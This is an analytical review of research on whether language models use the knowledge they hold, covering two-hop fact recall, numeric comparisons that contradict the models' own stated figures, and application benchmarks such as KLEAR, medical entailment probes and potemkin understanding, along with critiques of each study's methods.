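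These rates are generous, because a case counted as corrected if any combination of a later and an earlier layer produced the right answer. A model with 32 layers has 496 such combinations, and some may have worked by chance. The evidence on timing is also mixed, since the bridge entity appeared later in failed cases than in successful ones for four of the six models, but slightly earlier for the other two.

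This explanation may account for the limited benefit of making models larger. Mor Geva, one of the researchers, told Communications of the ACM that bigger models still tend to use the first half of their layers to extract a single fact, because there is no pressure to use fewer. In the successful cases, the bridge entity first appeared about 28% of the way through the layers of Llama 3 8B and 34% of the way through those of Llama 3 70B.

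Later work supports part of this account. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, trained a small eight-layer model from scratch on invented facts, so they controlled everything it had seen. The model learned each fact separately and also trained on some combinations of two facts. It could then answer a new two-hop question only if its training had included other combinations that used the second fact. Otherwise its accuracy stayed near chance, however long the training lasted. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), larger models fine-tuned on invented facts also failed to combine two of them, though they could combine an invented fact with a real one.

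Zhang and colleagues found that their model had identified the bridge entity by layer 5, even for questions it went on to fail. When the model learned a fact in isolation, the lower layers looked it up and the upper layers turned the result into an output. The upper layers therefore never learned to look up that fact. The researchers then made the upper four layers share weights with the lower four, so that the model went through the same layers twice. This version succeeded on every type of two-hop question in the test, including the types the original model always failed.

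Liu and colleagues found that with two facts, the bridge entity became readable before the answer, as Biran and colleagues had reported. This order did not hold in longer chains. With four facts, the final answer in Llama 3 8B became readable at layer 4.2 on average, before the first bridge entity at layer 5.6. Liu and colleagues suggest that the wording of the whole question can activate likely answers before the model has worked through the steps. A strict sequence of lookups therefore describes two-hop questions better than longer ones.

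### Right answers that skip a step

A model can get a two-hop question right without combining two facts. It may complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" with "Yoko Ono" because texts about the song often mention her. Researchers call this a *shortcut*. Some questions contain their own answer. One of Khandelwal and Pavlick's examples goes from the Toyota Alphard, a car, to the company Toyota to the city of Toyota, where the company has its headquarters, so a model could get it right by copying "Toyota" from the question.

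Shortcuts make the compositionality gap look smaller. In the earlier example, the model got 36 of 60 combined questions right. If it used shortcuts on 10 of those 36, those 10 don't measure its ability to combine facts. Removing them leaves 24 failures out of 50, and the gap rises from 40% to 48%.

Biran and colleagues looked for shortcuts by deleting part of the question. For example, to test "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", they asked each model to complete "The spouse of the performer is" and "The spouse of Imagine is", and dropped the original phrase if the model answered "Yoko Ono" to either. This removed 10% to 14% of their 82,020 phrases, depending on the model. Detkov and colleagues instead dropped any chain of facts in which Wikidata linked the starting point directly to the answer, or in which an earlier name contained a later one.

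Meng and colleagues found many cases in which a model answered the combined question correctly but failed one of its parts. For Chinese questions with at least one document in another language, the model couldn't identify the bridge entity in 33% of the cases in which its final answer was right. These cases might suggest that the model used a shortcut, though the researchers had already removed questions that it could answer with one of the documents missing.

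Further tests made simple shortcuts a less likely explanation. Meng and colleagues deleted words from the documents and measured how much the probability of the correct answer changed. The document that identified the bridge entity accounted for at least a third of the total effect, even when the model couldn't name that entity. Adding other documents on similar topics also hurt accuracy more than adding unrelated ones. The model apparently used information about Shirley Temple even though it couldn't say who had played Corliss Archer, so failing a component question doesn't prove that the model skipped that step.

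Khandelwal and Pavlick found signs that models can skip the intermediate step. When Llama 3 3B translated the opposite of a word into Spanish, the English opposite showed up clearly in its activations before the Spanish word did. When it gave the birth year of a film's director, they found no trace of the director, even when the answer was correct. Accuracy was only slightly higher on tasks where the bridge entity showed up more strongly. The model may have learned a direct link between films and years from its training text, or it may represent directors in a way that the method doesn't detect. Either way, late identification of the bridge entity can't explain every two-hop failure, since models sometimes succeed without a detectable bridge entity.

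### Recall or reasoning?

To find out whether the gap comes from recall or from reasoning, Detkov and colleagues supplied the facts in the prompt, as in the basic test. They replaced the real names with invented ones, so that the model couldn't rely on memory, and mixed in 16 other chains of facts as decoys. Every model got 100% of the two-hop questions right, compared with 37% to 64% from memory. These models can evidently combine two facts, so their failures on the original questions are mainly failures to recall a fact while answering a question that doesn't name the fact's subject.

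The studies of activations suggest that the model often fails to recall the second fact rather than the first. In the failed cases that Biran and colleagues examined, Llama 3 8B had identified the bridge entity 46% of the time, the same rate as in its successful cases. Liu and colleagues found that facts from later in the chain were harder to read from the activations when the model failed. Sometimes, though, the right answer was present in the upper layers but the model didn't give it. These cases are harder to classify, because the model had in some sense recalled the answer.

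Part of the gap may come from unreliable recall of individual facts. Suppose a model combines facts perfectly but has a 90% chance of recalling each fact when a question requires it. It will recall both facts only 81% of the time, so it will show a gap of 19% even though it has passed the knowledge check. A gap of 40% would require the chance of recalling each fact to be about 77%. A strict knowledge check would remove many of the less reliable facts, so the remaining gap would better measure failures to combine facts.

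Supplying the facts doesn't always solve the problem. In *Physics of Language Models* (2026), researchers trained models with 8 billion parameters on a trillion words or parts of words, then gave them seven short sentences: three stating people's birth years, three stating that someone was born in the same year as someone else, and a question about one of these people. Guessing would give 33.3% accuracy. The best models reached about 50%, and most of that advantage disappeared when the researchers added a few paragraphs of unrelated text. The sentences contained every fact the models needed, so these were application failures.

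Detkov and colleagues tested far more capable models, but these had similar trouble with a different task. The prompt listed the links in a random network of 50 to 60 points. The DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models could name a direct neighbour of a given point 99% to 100% of the time, but a point exactly two links away only 9% to 40% of the time. Finding a point two links away is harder than following a chain of facts about a film and its director, because each point has about three neighbours on average and the model has to rule out any candidate it could also reach in one step.

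When a large model fails to answer a two-hop question from memory, the cause is therefore most likely a recall failure if the question describes a single path from one fact to the next. For small models, or for questions with many possible paths, an experimenter has to test the model with the facts supplied before drawing that conclusion.

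## Do models use the numbers they know when they compare and calculate?

The question "Which river is longer, the Danube or the Rhine?" is easier than a two-hop question in one respect, because it names both rivers and the model doesn't have to find a bridge entity. The model only needs to recall the two lengths and compare them.

In *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked ten open models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters thousands of questions like this. The models' answers often contradicted the numbers they had stated themselves.

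### Asking for the numbers and for the comparison

The questions cover ten attributes: river length, mountain height, building height, country population, city population, stadium capacity, university enrolment, the atomic number of elements, the hotness of chilli peppers, and the number of social media followers of well-known people. The researchers paired each item with one from the lower half of the range and one from the upper half to get both close and lopsided comparisons. They argue that few of these pairs appear side by side on the web, so a model is unlikely to have memorized the answers.

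The researchers gave each model twelve versions of every pair. They asked for the larger item in three wordings and the smaller in three others, and used each wording with the names in both orders. They told the model to reply with the name only. In separate conversations, they asked for each number in three wordings and kept the reply the model had assigned the highest probability. Thinking was off throughout the main experiment.

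Lehmann and colleagues then calculated three scores:

- *Pairwise accuracy* is the share of comparisons that the model answers correctly.
- *Numerical accuracy* is the share of comparisons for which the model's own numbers put the two items in the right order. The numbers themselves can be well off.
- *Internal consistency* is the share of comparisons in which the model's answer agrees with the order of its own numbers.

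The rivers Breg and Krka, for example, are 49 and 73 kilometres long. When asked for the lengths, Qwen3-32B gave 120 kilometres for the Breg and 76 for the Krka. These figures put the rivers in the wrong order, so the pair counts against numerical accuracy. In a later run with thinking on, the model was asked which river is shorter and answered "Breg". That is correct, so it counts towards pairwise accuracy, but against internal consistency, because the model's own figures make the Krka shorter.

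### Following the numbers would usually be better

In that case, Qwen3-32B's answer contradicted its own numbers and was correct. Over the whole test, however, numerical accuracy was substantially higher than pairwise accuracy, so the models would have done better if they had always followed their numbers.

Suppose a model's numbers put 80 of 100 pairs in the right order. Its answers match the numbers on 60 of those 80 pairs and on 10 of the other 20. The model is therefore right on those 60 pairs and on the 10 where its numbers give the wrong order but its answer doesn't match them, so its pairwise accuracy is 70%. If its answers had always matched its numbers, its accuracy would have been 80%.

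The smallest models did barely better than chance when comparing pairs of items. Larger models compared pairs more accurately, but their numerical estimates were not always more accurate. Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B gave more accurate numbers than some much larger models but made worse comparisons, so a lack of knowledge can't explain why they compared worse.

Some choices in the method may have widened the gap between the two scores, though they can't account for everything that swayed the comparisons. If a reply contained several figures, the researchers kept the one closest to the truth, which made the models' numerical answers look more accurate. For cities, they asked for the population including the metropolitan area, but the comparison asked only which city had the larger population. Rome has more inhabitants than Paris within the city limits, but Paris has more in its metropolitan area,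 so a model could answer all three questions correctly and still count as inconsistent. The researchers also dropped any pair for which a model gave no usable answer. For Llama3-8B, this removed 11.4% of the data on average and 47.6% for one attribute, which makes its ranking against other models less certain.

### Order, popularity and word association

Lehmann and colleagues tested three cues that a model might use in place of the numbers. The first two are the order of the items in the question and their popularity, measured by page views. The third is how closely a name is associated with words such as "longest" rather than "shortest", according to a standard set of word statistics. By this measure, the Mystic River looks longer than the Bega River, though it is less than half as long.

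A model's reliance on popularity is hard to tell apart from knowledge because famous things are often big. The more popular item was the larger one in 61% of river pairs and 68% of country pairs, so a model that always chose the more famous country would look fairly knowledgeable. For chemical elements, the share was only 24%, because the light elements are the familiar ones.

To separate the effects of the cues, the researchers sorted each model's comparisons by whether the larger item was also the more popular one, whether it came first, whether word association favoured it, and whether the model's own numbers favoured it. They then reduced each of the 16 resulting combinations to the size of the rarest, so that every cue pointed to the right answer half the time, regardless of the other cues. This made the sample much smaller. For Qwen3-32B, 3,872 of 18,322 river comparisons remained,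 but only 90 of 4,704 country comparisons.

They measured the pull of each cue with a *risk ratio*:

risk ratio = accuracy when the cue favours the right answer / accuracy when it doesn't.

If a model is right 60% of the time when the longer river is the more popular one, and 50% of the time when it isn't, its risk ratio for popularity is 1.2. A ratio of 1 means the cue makes no difference.

| Cue | Risk ratio |
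|---|---|
| Order of the names | Up to almost 2 (Qwen3-1.7B) |
| Popularity | About 1.1 to 1.25 |
| Word association | About 1.05 to 1.15 |
| The model's own numbers | Rises with size, to about 1.5 in the largest models |

The order of the names was the strongest of the three shortcuts in every model. In most of the small and medium-sized models, it mattered more than whether the model's own numbers gave the correct ranking. Qwen3-1.7B was almost twice as likely to be right when the correct name was in the position it tended to choose.

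Risk ratios aren't directly comparable between models, because they depend on where each model starts. A 20-point rise gives a ratio of 1.5 if the model starts at 40%, but only 1.29 if it starts at 70%. The balanced sample also contains far more pairs with misleading numbers than ordinary use would, so it shows what influences an answer but not how often the model is right in ordinary use.

Lehmann and colleagues also trained a simple statistical model to guess each language model's choices from position, popularity and word association alone. On average, it guessed between 59% and 70% of the choices correctly, depending on the language model. For the smallest language models, these guesses were more accurate than guesses based on the models' own numbers.

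### Small and large models

The clearest cases are those where the cues point to one item and the model's numbers point to the other. In these cases, small models more often followed the cues, and large models more often followed the numbers.

The large models were also selective about when they used their numbers. The 32-billion-parameter models tended to follow their numbers when the two figures were further apart and the cues when they were closer together. The average gap differed by about 0.79 standard deviations between the two cases, compared with 0.04 for the models with about 1 billion parameters. This is a sensible way to use rough figures, which can show which river is longer if one is ten times as long as the other but may mislead if they are nearly equal. The larger models were also more likely to fall back on the cues when their numbers were inaccurate or changed with the wording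 of the question.

Lehmann and colleagues conclude that large models make better comparisons because they choose more sensibly between two strategies. But the same pattern could arise without any choice if a model represented each river's length only imprecisely. Its answers would then agree with its stated numbers when the difference was large and be open to other influences when it was small. Lehmann and colleagues call this part of their analysis descriptive rather than causal.

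The study includes no closed models and none larger than 32 billion parameters, so it doesn't measure how often today's leading models contradict their own numbers. The trend with size suggests that they do so less often than the models tested.

### Comparisons with written reasoning

With thinking turned on, a model can write down both lengths before it answers. When Lehmann and colleagues turned it on in the three Qwen3 models, pairwise accuracy rose by 5 to 9 percentage points and internal consistency rose by nearly as much. The three cues lost almost all their influence in the 8- and 32-billion-parameter models, but the order of the names still had a strong effect in the 1.7-billion-parameter model.

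Internal consistency remained well below 100%. The researchers read a sample of the reasoning and found that the models sometimes settled on an answer first and then produced numbers to justify it, and sometimes used no numbers. For example, when Qwen3-32B compared the Breg and the Krka, it guessed lengths of about 30 and 70 kilometres, doubted these figures, and then argued that a river famous for its waterfalls was probably the longer one.

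Some of the remaining inconsistency comes from how the study measures it. The researchers compared the answers the model gave after thinking with numbers they had collected without thinking. Without thinking, Qwen3-8B rated the Dragon's Breath pepper at 1 million units of hotness and the Trinidad Scorpion Butch T at 1.4 million. While thinking, it recalled about 2.5 million and 1.4 million, which are close to the true values, and correctly named the Butch T as the milder pepper. Thinking had improved its recall, and its answer followed from the numbers it recalled, but the study counted the answer as inconsistent because it contradicted the earlier ratings.

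### Is a quick answer a choice of method?

A person asked whether the Danube is longer than the Rhine usually relies on a general impression of the two rivers, which is often good enough, rather than recalling their lengths in kilometres. A model that answers immediately may do something similar. If so, its inconsistency shows which method it used but is weak evidence of what it can do. The prompt encouraged this method by asking only for a name.

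The results for the larger models partly support this view. They relied on their numbers most when the numbers were most useful, and they largely stopped responding to the cues when thinking was on. A model that could not compare two recalled numbers would not have improved in this way. Popularity is also a reasonable way to guess about countries, since it gives the right answer about two times in three.

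Order is different because a river's position in the question carries no information about its length. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) defines a heuristic as a cue that helps predict a model's answer but doesn't fully implement the correct rule for comparing. Judging 3 kilometres against 500 metres by the numbers alone would be an example. A rule like that can still be worth using if it is usually right, but "choose the first name" is right only half the time in a test that presents every pair in both orders. Relying on order therefore doesn't seem like a sensible choice of method, and order still affected Qwen3-1.7B's answers even when the model could reason first.

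"Choice" may also be the wrong word when thinking is off, because the model then has to recall two numbers and compare them before it writes anything. It may be unable to do that even though it can do each part separately. The two-hop studies found a similar limit.

For the larger models, then, the errors on quick comparisons seem to be mostly failures to recall the numbers in context. The self-recall version of the basic test could check this. If a model wrote that the two rivers were 120 and 76 kilometres long and still called the first one shorter, that would be an application failure.

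### Single steps in problems the model fails

This defence is weaker for exam problems, because the model writes out its working and has to use intermediate results in later steps. *Classroom Final Exam* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) contains 449 problems from university courses, mainly in physics, mathematics and engineering, with the instructors' solutions. The best model tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, solved 59.7% of them.

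To find out why strong models fail, the researchers examined Gemini 3 Flash, which had failed 126 of the 305 problems that don't involve an image. They split each instructor's solution into steps, each with a question and a checkable answer. In one problem, the model has to find the current in a wire that joins two metal plates, which have a slightly conducting material between them that holds electric charge. The solution has 11 steps, which include stating a formula for the current, working out how the charge decays over time, and combining two terms that cancel, making the current zero.

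In the first experiment, the model had to answer the question for a single step, given the original problem and all the earlier steps with their correct answers. At most positions in the solution, it was right about 80 to 90% of the time. Gao, Yang and colleagues conclude that an inability to do individual steps is not the main problem.

The figure doesn't support a conclusion that strong. The failed problems had 11 steps on average, and errors add up over that many steps, as they do over two hops. If the steps are independent, a model that gets each one right 80 to 90% of the time will complete all 11 only 9 to 31% of the time, so ordinary slips could explain many of the failures. But an average of about 90% would also result if every problem had ten steps that the model always got right and one that it never did. In that case, each failure could come from a single missing fact or skill.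 Telling these possibilities apart would require knowing how the errors are spread within each problem.

The second experiment tested whether giving the model one step would help it solve the whole problem. The model received the original problem plus a single step, either as a question alone or as a question with its answer. The question alone helped little. Adding the answer helped meaningfully, nearly as much as listing the questions for every step up to that point without their answers. Including the answer made the most difference for steps in the middle of a solution.

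This is good evidence that the model's main difficulty isn't working out which questions to ask. The question-only version is also a rough control for lucky second attempts.

But some of the improvement may be trivial, because a late step can reveal the result. In the plates problem, the answer to the tenth step is that the current divided by the area is zero, which leaves nothing to work out. This matters less for the middle steps, where the advantage was greatest.

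The experiment doesn't separate recall from calculation either. Some steps in the plates problem require a fact, such as the formula for how quickly the charge decays, and others require algebra. Supplying the formula would fix a recall failure, while supplying the result of the algebra would fix an execution failure. The reported averages combine both kinds of step, so they show that correct intermediate results help, but not why the model lacked them. Labelling each step as recall or calculation would let researchers use the same experiment to find out.

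### Defining a concept after failing the exercise

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *CORE*, tested more directly whether a model knows the mathematics an exercise requires. They translated a Chinese algebra textbook into English, partly to reduce the chance that models had already seen its exercises, and gave GPT-4o the book's multiple-choice questions. When the model got one wrong because of a conceptual error, they asked it to describe the concept involved, such as linear independence. Most of its descriptions were accurate and complete.

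One of the failed exercises involved the rational root theorem. If a fraction *p*/*q* in lowest terms solves a polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, then *p* divides the constant term and *q* divides the leading coefficient. For example, 3/2 solves 2*x*² − 5*x* + 3 = 0, and its numerator divides the constant term, 3, while its denominator divides the leading coefficient, 2. GPT-4o stated the theorem correctly. But the exercise had swapped the numerator and the denominator, and GPT-4o answered as though they were in their usual places.

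Gao, Xu and colleagues describe this check as informal and give no count beyond "the majority of cases". Like any knowledge check, it doesn't show whether GPT-4o failed to recall the concept during the exercise or recalled it but misapplied it. It would also help to know how often GPT-4o could define the concepts behind the exercises it got right. If that rate was about the same, being able to state a definition would be a weak sign that the model can use it.

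The same paper includes a larger test of 1,110 quiz questions that a model wrote from the textbook's definitions. A smaller model, Qwen2-Math-7B, answered 74.3% of them correctly. When it had to answer each question correctly with the options in their original order and in three others, its score fell to 45.9%. The researchers attribute this drop to shallow heuristics. But a model with an independent 74.3% chance of answering each version correctly would get all four right only about 30% of the time. When the researchers took a majority vote over repeated answers, the score fell much less, from 87.0% to 76.0%. Much of the larger drop therefore seems to come from answers that vary from one attempt to the next, rather than from the order of the options.

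In one case, the researchers tested a version of Qwen2-Math-7B that they had trained further on such quizzes, with and without the definition of an orthogonal matrix in the prompt. They asked which of several matrices must be orthogonal if *A* and *B* are. A matrix is orthogonal if multiplying it by its transpose (the same matrix with rows and columns exchanged) gives the identity matrix. The product *AB* is orthogonal, since (*AB*)ᵀ(*AB*) = *B*ᵀ*A*ᵀ*AB* = *B*ᵀ*B* = *I*, but the sum *A* + *B* may not be. The model chose the wrong option both times, so it either misapplied the definition or ignored it, rather than failing to recall it.

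## Can models apply a rule they can state to a new case?

In the orthogonal-matrix question, a model had the definition in its prompt and still chose the wrong answer. Measuring how often this happens requires questions that use the same rule but differ in how hard it is to apply. Existing exams are poorly suited to this. Kim and colleagues labelled 7,340 questions from three Korean question sets and found that 61.1% ask only for a fact or rule. The questions where knowledge is hardest to apply also cover more specialised subjects, so a model that fails them may just know less about those subjects.

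Kim and colleagues built the KLEAR question set to get around this. It distinguishes four levels of application. In the table, the A0 example comes from an existing question set. The other three come from the labelling instructions and use a rule that employers must give 30 days' notice of dismissal.

| Level | What the model has to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A0 | Recall a fact or rule that is itself the answer | How many justices sit on Korea's Constitutional Court? |
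| A1 | Apply a rule to a case that plainly matches it | An employer dismisses a worker immediately, without notice. Is this legal? |
| A2 | Judge from the details whether the case meets the rule's condition | An employer tells a worker not to come in "from a month from now". Is this enough notice? |
| A3 | Decide which of several competing rules governs the case | A worker's serious misconduct may justify immediate dismissal. Does the notice rule or the exception apply? |

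### Holding the knowledge fixed

Kim and colleagues started with A1 and A2 exam questions and had GPT-5.5 write an *anchor bundle* for each. The bundle lists the facts and rules, usually about eight, behind both the right answer and the wrong options. It also describes how they relate and what knowledge the new questions must not require. GPT-5.5 then wrote harder questions from the bundle. When the researchers withheld the bundle and only told the model to keep to the original knowledge, 20.4% of its drafts needed outside knowledge, compared with 1.9% when it had the bundle. After automatic and human checks, 287 questions remained.

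In one source question, an analyst hangs charcoal in the air above fire debris to collect traces of an accelerant, and the model has to name the method. The answer is adsorption, because the vapour sticks to the charcoal. The A2 version mentions only "small black carbonaceous granules", so the model has to work out what they do. The A3 version has the same answer but adds details that point to other methods. For example, the analyst heats the container in a water bath, which suggests steam distillation, and later puts the charcoal in a solvent, which suggests solvent extraction.

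Thirty A1 source questions have both an A2 and an A3 version. On these, application failures made up 37.3% of three Korean models' errors at A1, 60.0% at A2 and 76.9% at A3. The share of knowledge failures fell from 41.8% at A1 to 14.3% at A3.

These shares come from GPT-5.4, which read each model's reasoning and labelled the error, and there is reason to doubt them. If all three versions need the same knowledge, a model that lacks it at A1 should still lack it at A3. But by a rough calculation, knowledge failures fell from at least a quarter of all answers at A1 to about a tenth at A3. One possible reason is that each question depends on only part of the bundle, so the harder version may not need the fact the model lacked.

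### Supplying the facts and their relations

A better test is to supply the knowledge. Each model answered every question first with no added facts, then with three facts from the bundle, and then with those facts plus statements of how they relate. The table gives accuracy on the 209 A3 questions, partly calculated from the error counts Kim and colleagues report.

| Model | Question alone | With facts | With facts and relations |
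|---|---|---|---|
| Solar Open | 28.2% | 62.7% | 77.0% |
| A.X K1 | 37.3% | 64.6% | 79.9% |
| K-EXAONE | 45.5% | 75.6% | 87.1% |
| GLM-4.7 | 60.3% | 81.3% | 87.6% |
| Qwen3.5 | 68.9% | 80.9% | 87.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 81.8% | 89.5% | 94.3% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 92.3% | 94.3% | 97.1% |
| Aya Expanse 32B | 23.4% | 36.8% | 50.7% |

With the facts supplied, seven of the eight models had accuracies between 62.7% and 94.3%. This range excludes Aya Expanse 32B, which doesn't reason before answering and often gave no readable answer. At A2, the same seven reached 83.3% to 100%. Adding the relations raised A3 accuracy by 2.9 to 15.3 percentage points across all eight models.

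Adding the facts alone to the prompt corrected many errors that GPT-5.4 had classified as application failures. At A3, GPT-5.4 put about 290 of the three Korean models' 395 errors in that category. With the facts, the models made only 203 errors of any kind, so at least 87 of the supposed application failures disappeared. Perhaps the models had recalled the rules too loosely to apply them, and exact wording helped. Some errors might also have disappeared on a second attempt without the facts, and a matched control would have tested this.

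The gain from the relations could also come from either better application or new knowledge. On the A3 fire question, A.X K1 first chose the headspace method, which analyses the air above the debris, because the vapour had collected there. Given definitions of the methods, it switched to solvent extraction. It answered correctly only after reading that the method depends on how the analyst captures the substance, not on where. Kim and colleagues treat such a statement as help with application, but it is also a fact about how forensic scientists classify methods, which A.X K1 may not have known. Similarly, an employment lawyer who knows the notice rule and the misconduct exception also needs to know which takes priority.

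Kim and colleagues took nearly all their source questions from those that at least two of the three Korean models had failed, and they kept a new question only if a small model, GPT-5-nano, got it wrong. This selection makes the accuracies lower than they would be on ordinary questions. The GPT-5-nano screening may also understate the difference between levels, because the model got more of the A2 drafts right than the A3 drafts, so the A2 questions that remained are unusually hard.

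No model scored higher at A3 than at A2 on the 30 matched sets, but only A.X K1's drop, from 51.7% to 21.7%, was statistically significant. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 93.3% at both levels. Kim and colleagues note that the questions may favour GPT-6.1 Sol because another OpenAI model wrote them.

### Recognising an application and producing one

Jullien, Valentino and Freitas (2025), in *The Knowledge-Reasoning Dissociation*, report a much larger gap between knowledge and its use. They gave six models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, a short medical description and a statement, and asked whether the description entails the statement, contradicts it or leaves it open. The 40 items test four skills: telling whether a result shows that a treatment works, checking whether a drug and dose suit a patient, weighing evidence against a doctor's opinion, and judging risk.

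Each item had two true-or-false probes, one applying the relevant medical knowledge correctly and the other misapplying it. The models got 91.8% of the probes right. They averaged 25% on the main tasks according to the paper's summary, or about 21% according to its detailed results. Their accuracy was about 4% on the items about drugs and doses.

One of these items describes a 68-year-old woman with diabetes and severely impaired kidneys who takes 1,000 mg of metformin twice a day. It pairs her case with the statement that the treatment should improve her blood sugar, reduce her cardiovascular risk and protect her kidneys. The expected answer is "contradiction", because metformin is dangerous for a patient with such weak kidneys. One reply was "neutral", on the grounds that metformin isn't known for protecting kidneys, with no mention of the danger. Yet the models consistently accepted the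 probe, a statement that the dose is contraindicated because severe kidney impairment greatly increases the risk of lactic acidosis, a build-up of acid in the blood.

The probe is much easier than the main task because it already states that the kidneys matter, what the danger is and what conclusion follows, so the model only has to agree. In the main task, the model has to pick out the kidney problem from the other details and recall what it means for metformin.

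The models were also told to use "established medical knowledge" in the probes, whereas in the main task they were asked only how the statement relates to the description. A model could reasonably treat the main task as reading comprehension. The second probe is false, so the models at least did not score well by agreeing with everything.

The scoring is also a problem. The models averaged 21%, below the 33% that guessing among three answers would give, which suggests that they chose answers by a different convention from the researchers. Jullien and colleagues define a contradiction as a pair of sentences that can't both be true. By that definition, "neutral" is a defensible answer, because a dangerous dose of metformin may still lower blood sugar.

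In another item, 8 of 20 wounds healed within two weeks of treatment with silver sulfadiazine, there was no untreated comparison group, and the claim to be judged is that the drug speeds up healing. The template answer for such items is "contradiction", but the paper's discussion treats "neutral" as correct. If the template determined the score, a model that reasoned correctly about the missing comparison group would have lost the point.

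Other errors are harder to excuse. In one item, a woman has a fever, pain in her side and painful urination, and her urine culture is positive for *E. coli*, but her doctor blames a pulled muscle. The model must judge the statement that she has a urinary tract infection. One reply described that diagnosis as reasonable on the objective evidence, but gave the answer "contradiction" because the doctor disagreed. The model had evidently connected the symptoms with the infection, so this looks like an application failure. Asking models to reason step by step raised average accuracy on the main tasks by only three percentage points.

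Jullien and colleagues conclude that models have the knowledge but lack the internal structure to use it. Their probes show only that models can recognise a correct application. A fairer check would be to ask an open question, such as whether any condition makes metformin unsafe. The researchers could also have stated the rule about kidney function before the main task, without applying it to the patient, to see whether the errors came from recall.

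### From a definition to an example

A definition in the model's own words is stronger evidence of knowledge than agreement with someone else's sentence. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) asked seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models then had to decide whether something was an example of each concept, produce an example that met certain constraints, and edit a text so that it became or stopped being an example.

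The researchers argue that exams work for people because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks a haiku's lines have five, eight and five syllables will define haiku wrongly and also write them wrongly. The researchers call a set of questions a *keystone* if any person who answers all of them correctly must understand the concept. For each possible example *x*, let *f*\*(*x*) be the correct verdict and *f*(*x*) the model's verdict. A model has *potemkin understanding* if *f*(*x*) = *f*\*(*x*) for every *x* in the keystone but not for every *x* outside it. The name refers to Potemkin villages, façades built to look like real settlements.

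For instance, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme. When asked to complete a poem in that scheme, it supplied a word that didn't rhyme, but it recognised this when asked about the result.

The models defined concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. The table shows how often they failed to use a concept they had defined correctly.

| Task | Reported failure rate | Share of answers that were wrong |
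|---|---|---|
| Classifying examples | 0.55 | About 27.5% |
| Producing examples | 0.40 | 40% |
| Editing examples | 0.40 | 40% |

The two columns differ for classification because Mancoridis and colleagues doubled its error rate, so that guessing between "yes" and "no" would score 1. This is a legitimate way to show how far a model is above chance, but a score of 0.55 means that models got nearly three quarters of the classifications right, not that they got most of them wrong. The doubling also makes classification look like the hardest task in the first column, although it is the easiest in the second.

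The knowledge check was also fairly light. Each model defined each concept once, and the researchers marked the definitions themselves. They also tested a stricter check, which credited a model with knowing a concept only if it also classified several examples correctly. Performance on further questions improved only modestly. But a model succeeded only if it answered ten more classification questions correctly, so even occasional mistakes would have kept the score low.

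The researchers also did not test people who could define the concepts on the same tasks. They judged from examples that people wouldn't make such mistakes. This judgment is convincing for a simple rhyme, but less so for deciding whether a Reddit post shows a particular psychological bias. Someone who understands sonnets can miscount a syllable, and under the formal definition, a person who answers every keystone question correctly but makes one mistake elsewhere also has potemkin understanding.

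To find out whether the models had consistent but mistaken ideas, the researchers asked them to produce an example or a non-example of a concept and then, in a separate conversation, to classify it. Once the same doubling is undone, the models contradicted themselves in about 11% of cases on average, from 1.5% for o3-mini to 32% for GPT-4o. DeepSeek-R1 contradicted itself only about 2% of the time but failed 39% of the tasks that asked for an example under constraints, so incoherence can't be the main explanation for its failures. It may have stable misconceptions or trouble with the constraints, such as the number of players in a game.

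A failure to recall in context is a less likely explanation here than in the medical items, because the questions name the concept. Asking whether two words form a slant rhyme should cue the model to recall what a slant rhyme is. The model may still lack other knowledge that the task needs, such as how the words sound. Putting the model's own definition in the prompt would show whether recall contributed to the failures, but the main experiment doesn't test this.

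### Answering one's own questions

Wu, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *The Missing vs. Unused Knowledge Hypothesis for Language Model Bottlenecks*, tried to show, without checking any particular fact, that a model has the knowledge it needs. They showed models pairs of very similar US patents and asked whether the two described the same invention. The correct answer was always no, since patent examiners had approved both as distinct. Llama 3.1 8B answered yes for about 70% of pairs.

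The researchers then asked the model what background knowledge would help it tell the patents apart. It wrote six questions about each patent, three on basic concepts and three on matters such as the purpose of the invention. They compared three ways of using these questions:

- The model saw the questions without answers, which reduced its errors modestly.
- The model answered the questions from memory and then judged the patents again. This reduced its errors substantially more.
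- The model answered the questions with the help of passages from computer science papers. This gave the lowest error rate, but the further improvement was smaller than the one from the original prompt to the model's own answers.

The second condition is a form of self-recall prompting. It adds no new information from outside, so any help from the model's answers must come from knowledge already in its weights or in the patents. Wu and colleagues conclude that most errors come from unused knowledge, and that missing knowledge accounts for only the smaller gain from the papers. They add that the model's own answers covered much the same topics as those based on the papers, but averaged 38 words compared with 62.

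The conclusion assumes that the model got better at telling patents apart, which the test can't show. The two patents in every pair were different, so a model that always answered no when asked whether they were the same would have made no errors. Some models did lean towards one answer. Mistral 7B tended to answer yes both when asked whether the patents were the same and when asked whether they were different, while Qwen 2.5 7B tended to answer no. Twelve questions and answers about two separate patents may simply make the patents look more different, even if the answers are wrong. Testing the same prompts on pairs that describe one invention in different words would show whether the model had become more accurate or just more likely to answer no.

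Even a real improvement might not come from stored knowledge. The prompt contains the patent descriptions, and writing answers about them may make the model compare them more carefully. Similarity of topic also does not show that the model's own answers are correct, and Wu and colleagues suspect that some are invented.

### What counts as knowing the rule?

All four studies report that models know things they don't use, but they set different standards for knowing.

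| Study | Evidence that the model knows the rule | Is the rule in the prompt for the applied question? |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, question alone | Another model finds the rule in its reasoning | No |
| Kim and colleagues, facts supplied | The experimenter provides the rule | Yes |
| Jullien and colleagues | It accepts a correct application and rejects an incorrect one | No |
| Mancoridis and colleagues | It writes a correct definition | No, but the question names the concept |
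| Wu and colleagues | It makes fewer errors after answering its own questions | Only if the model's own answers contain it |

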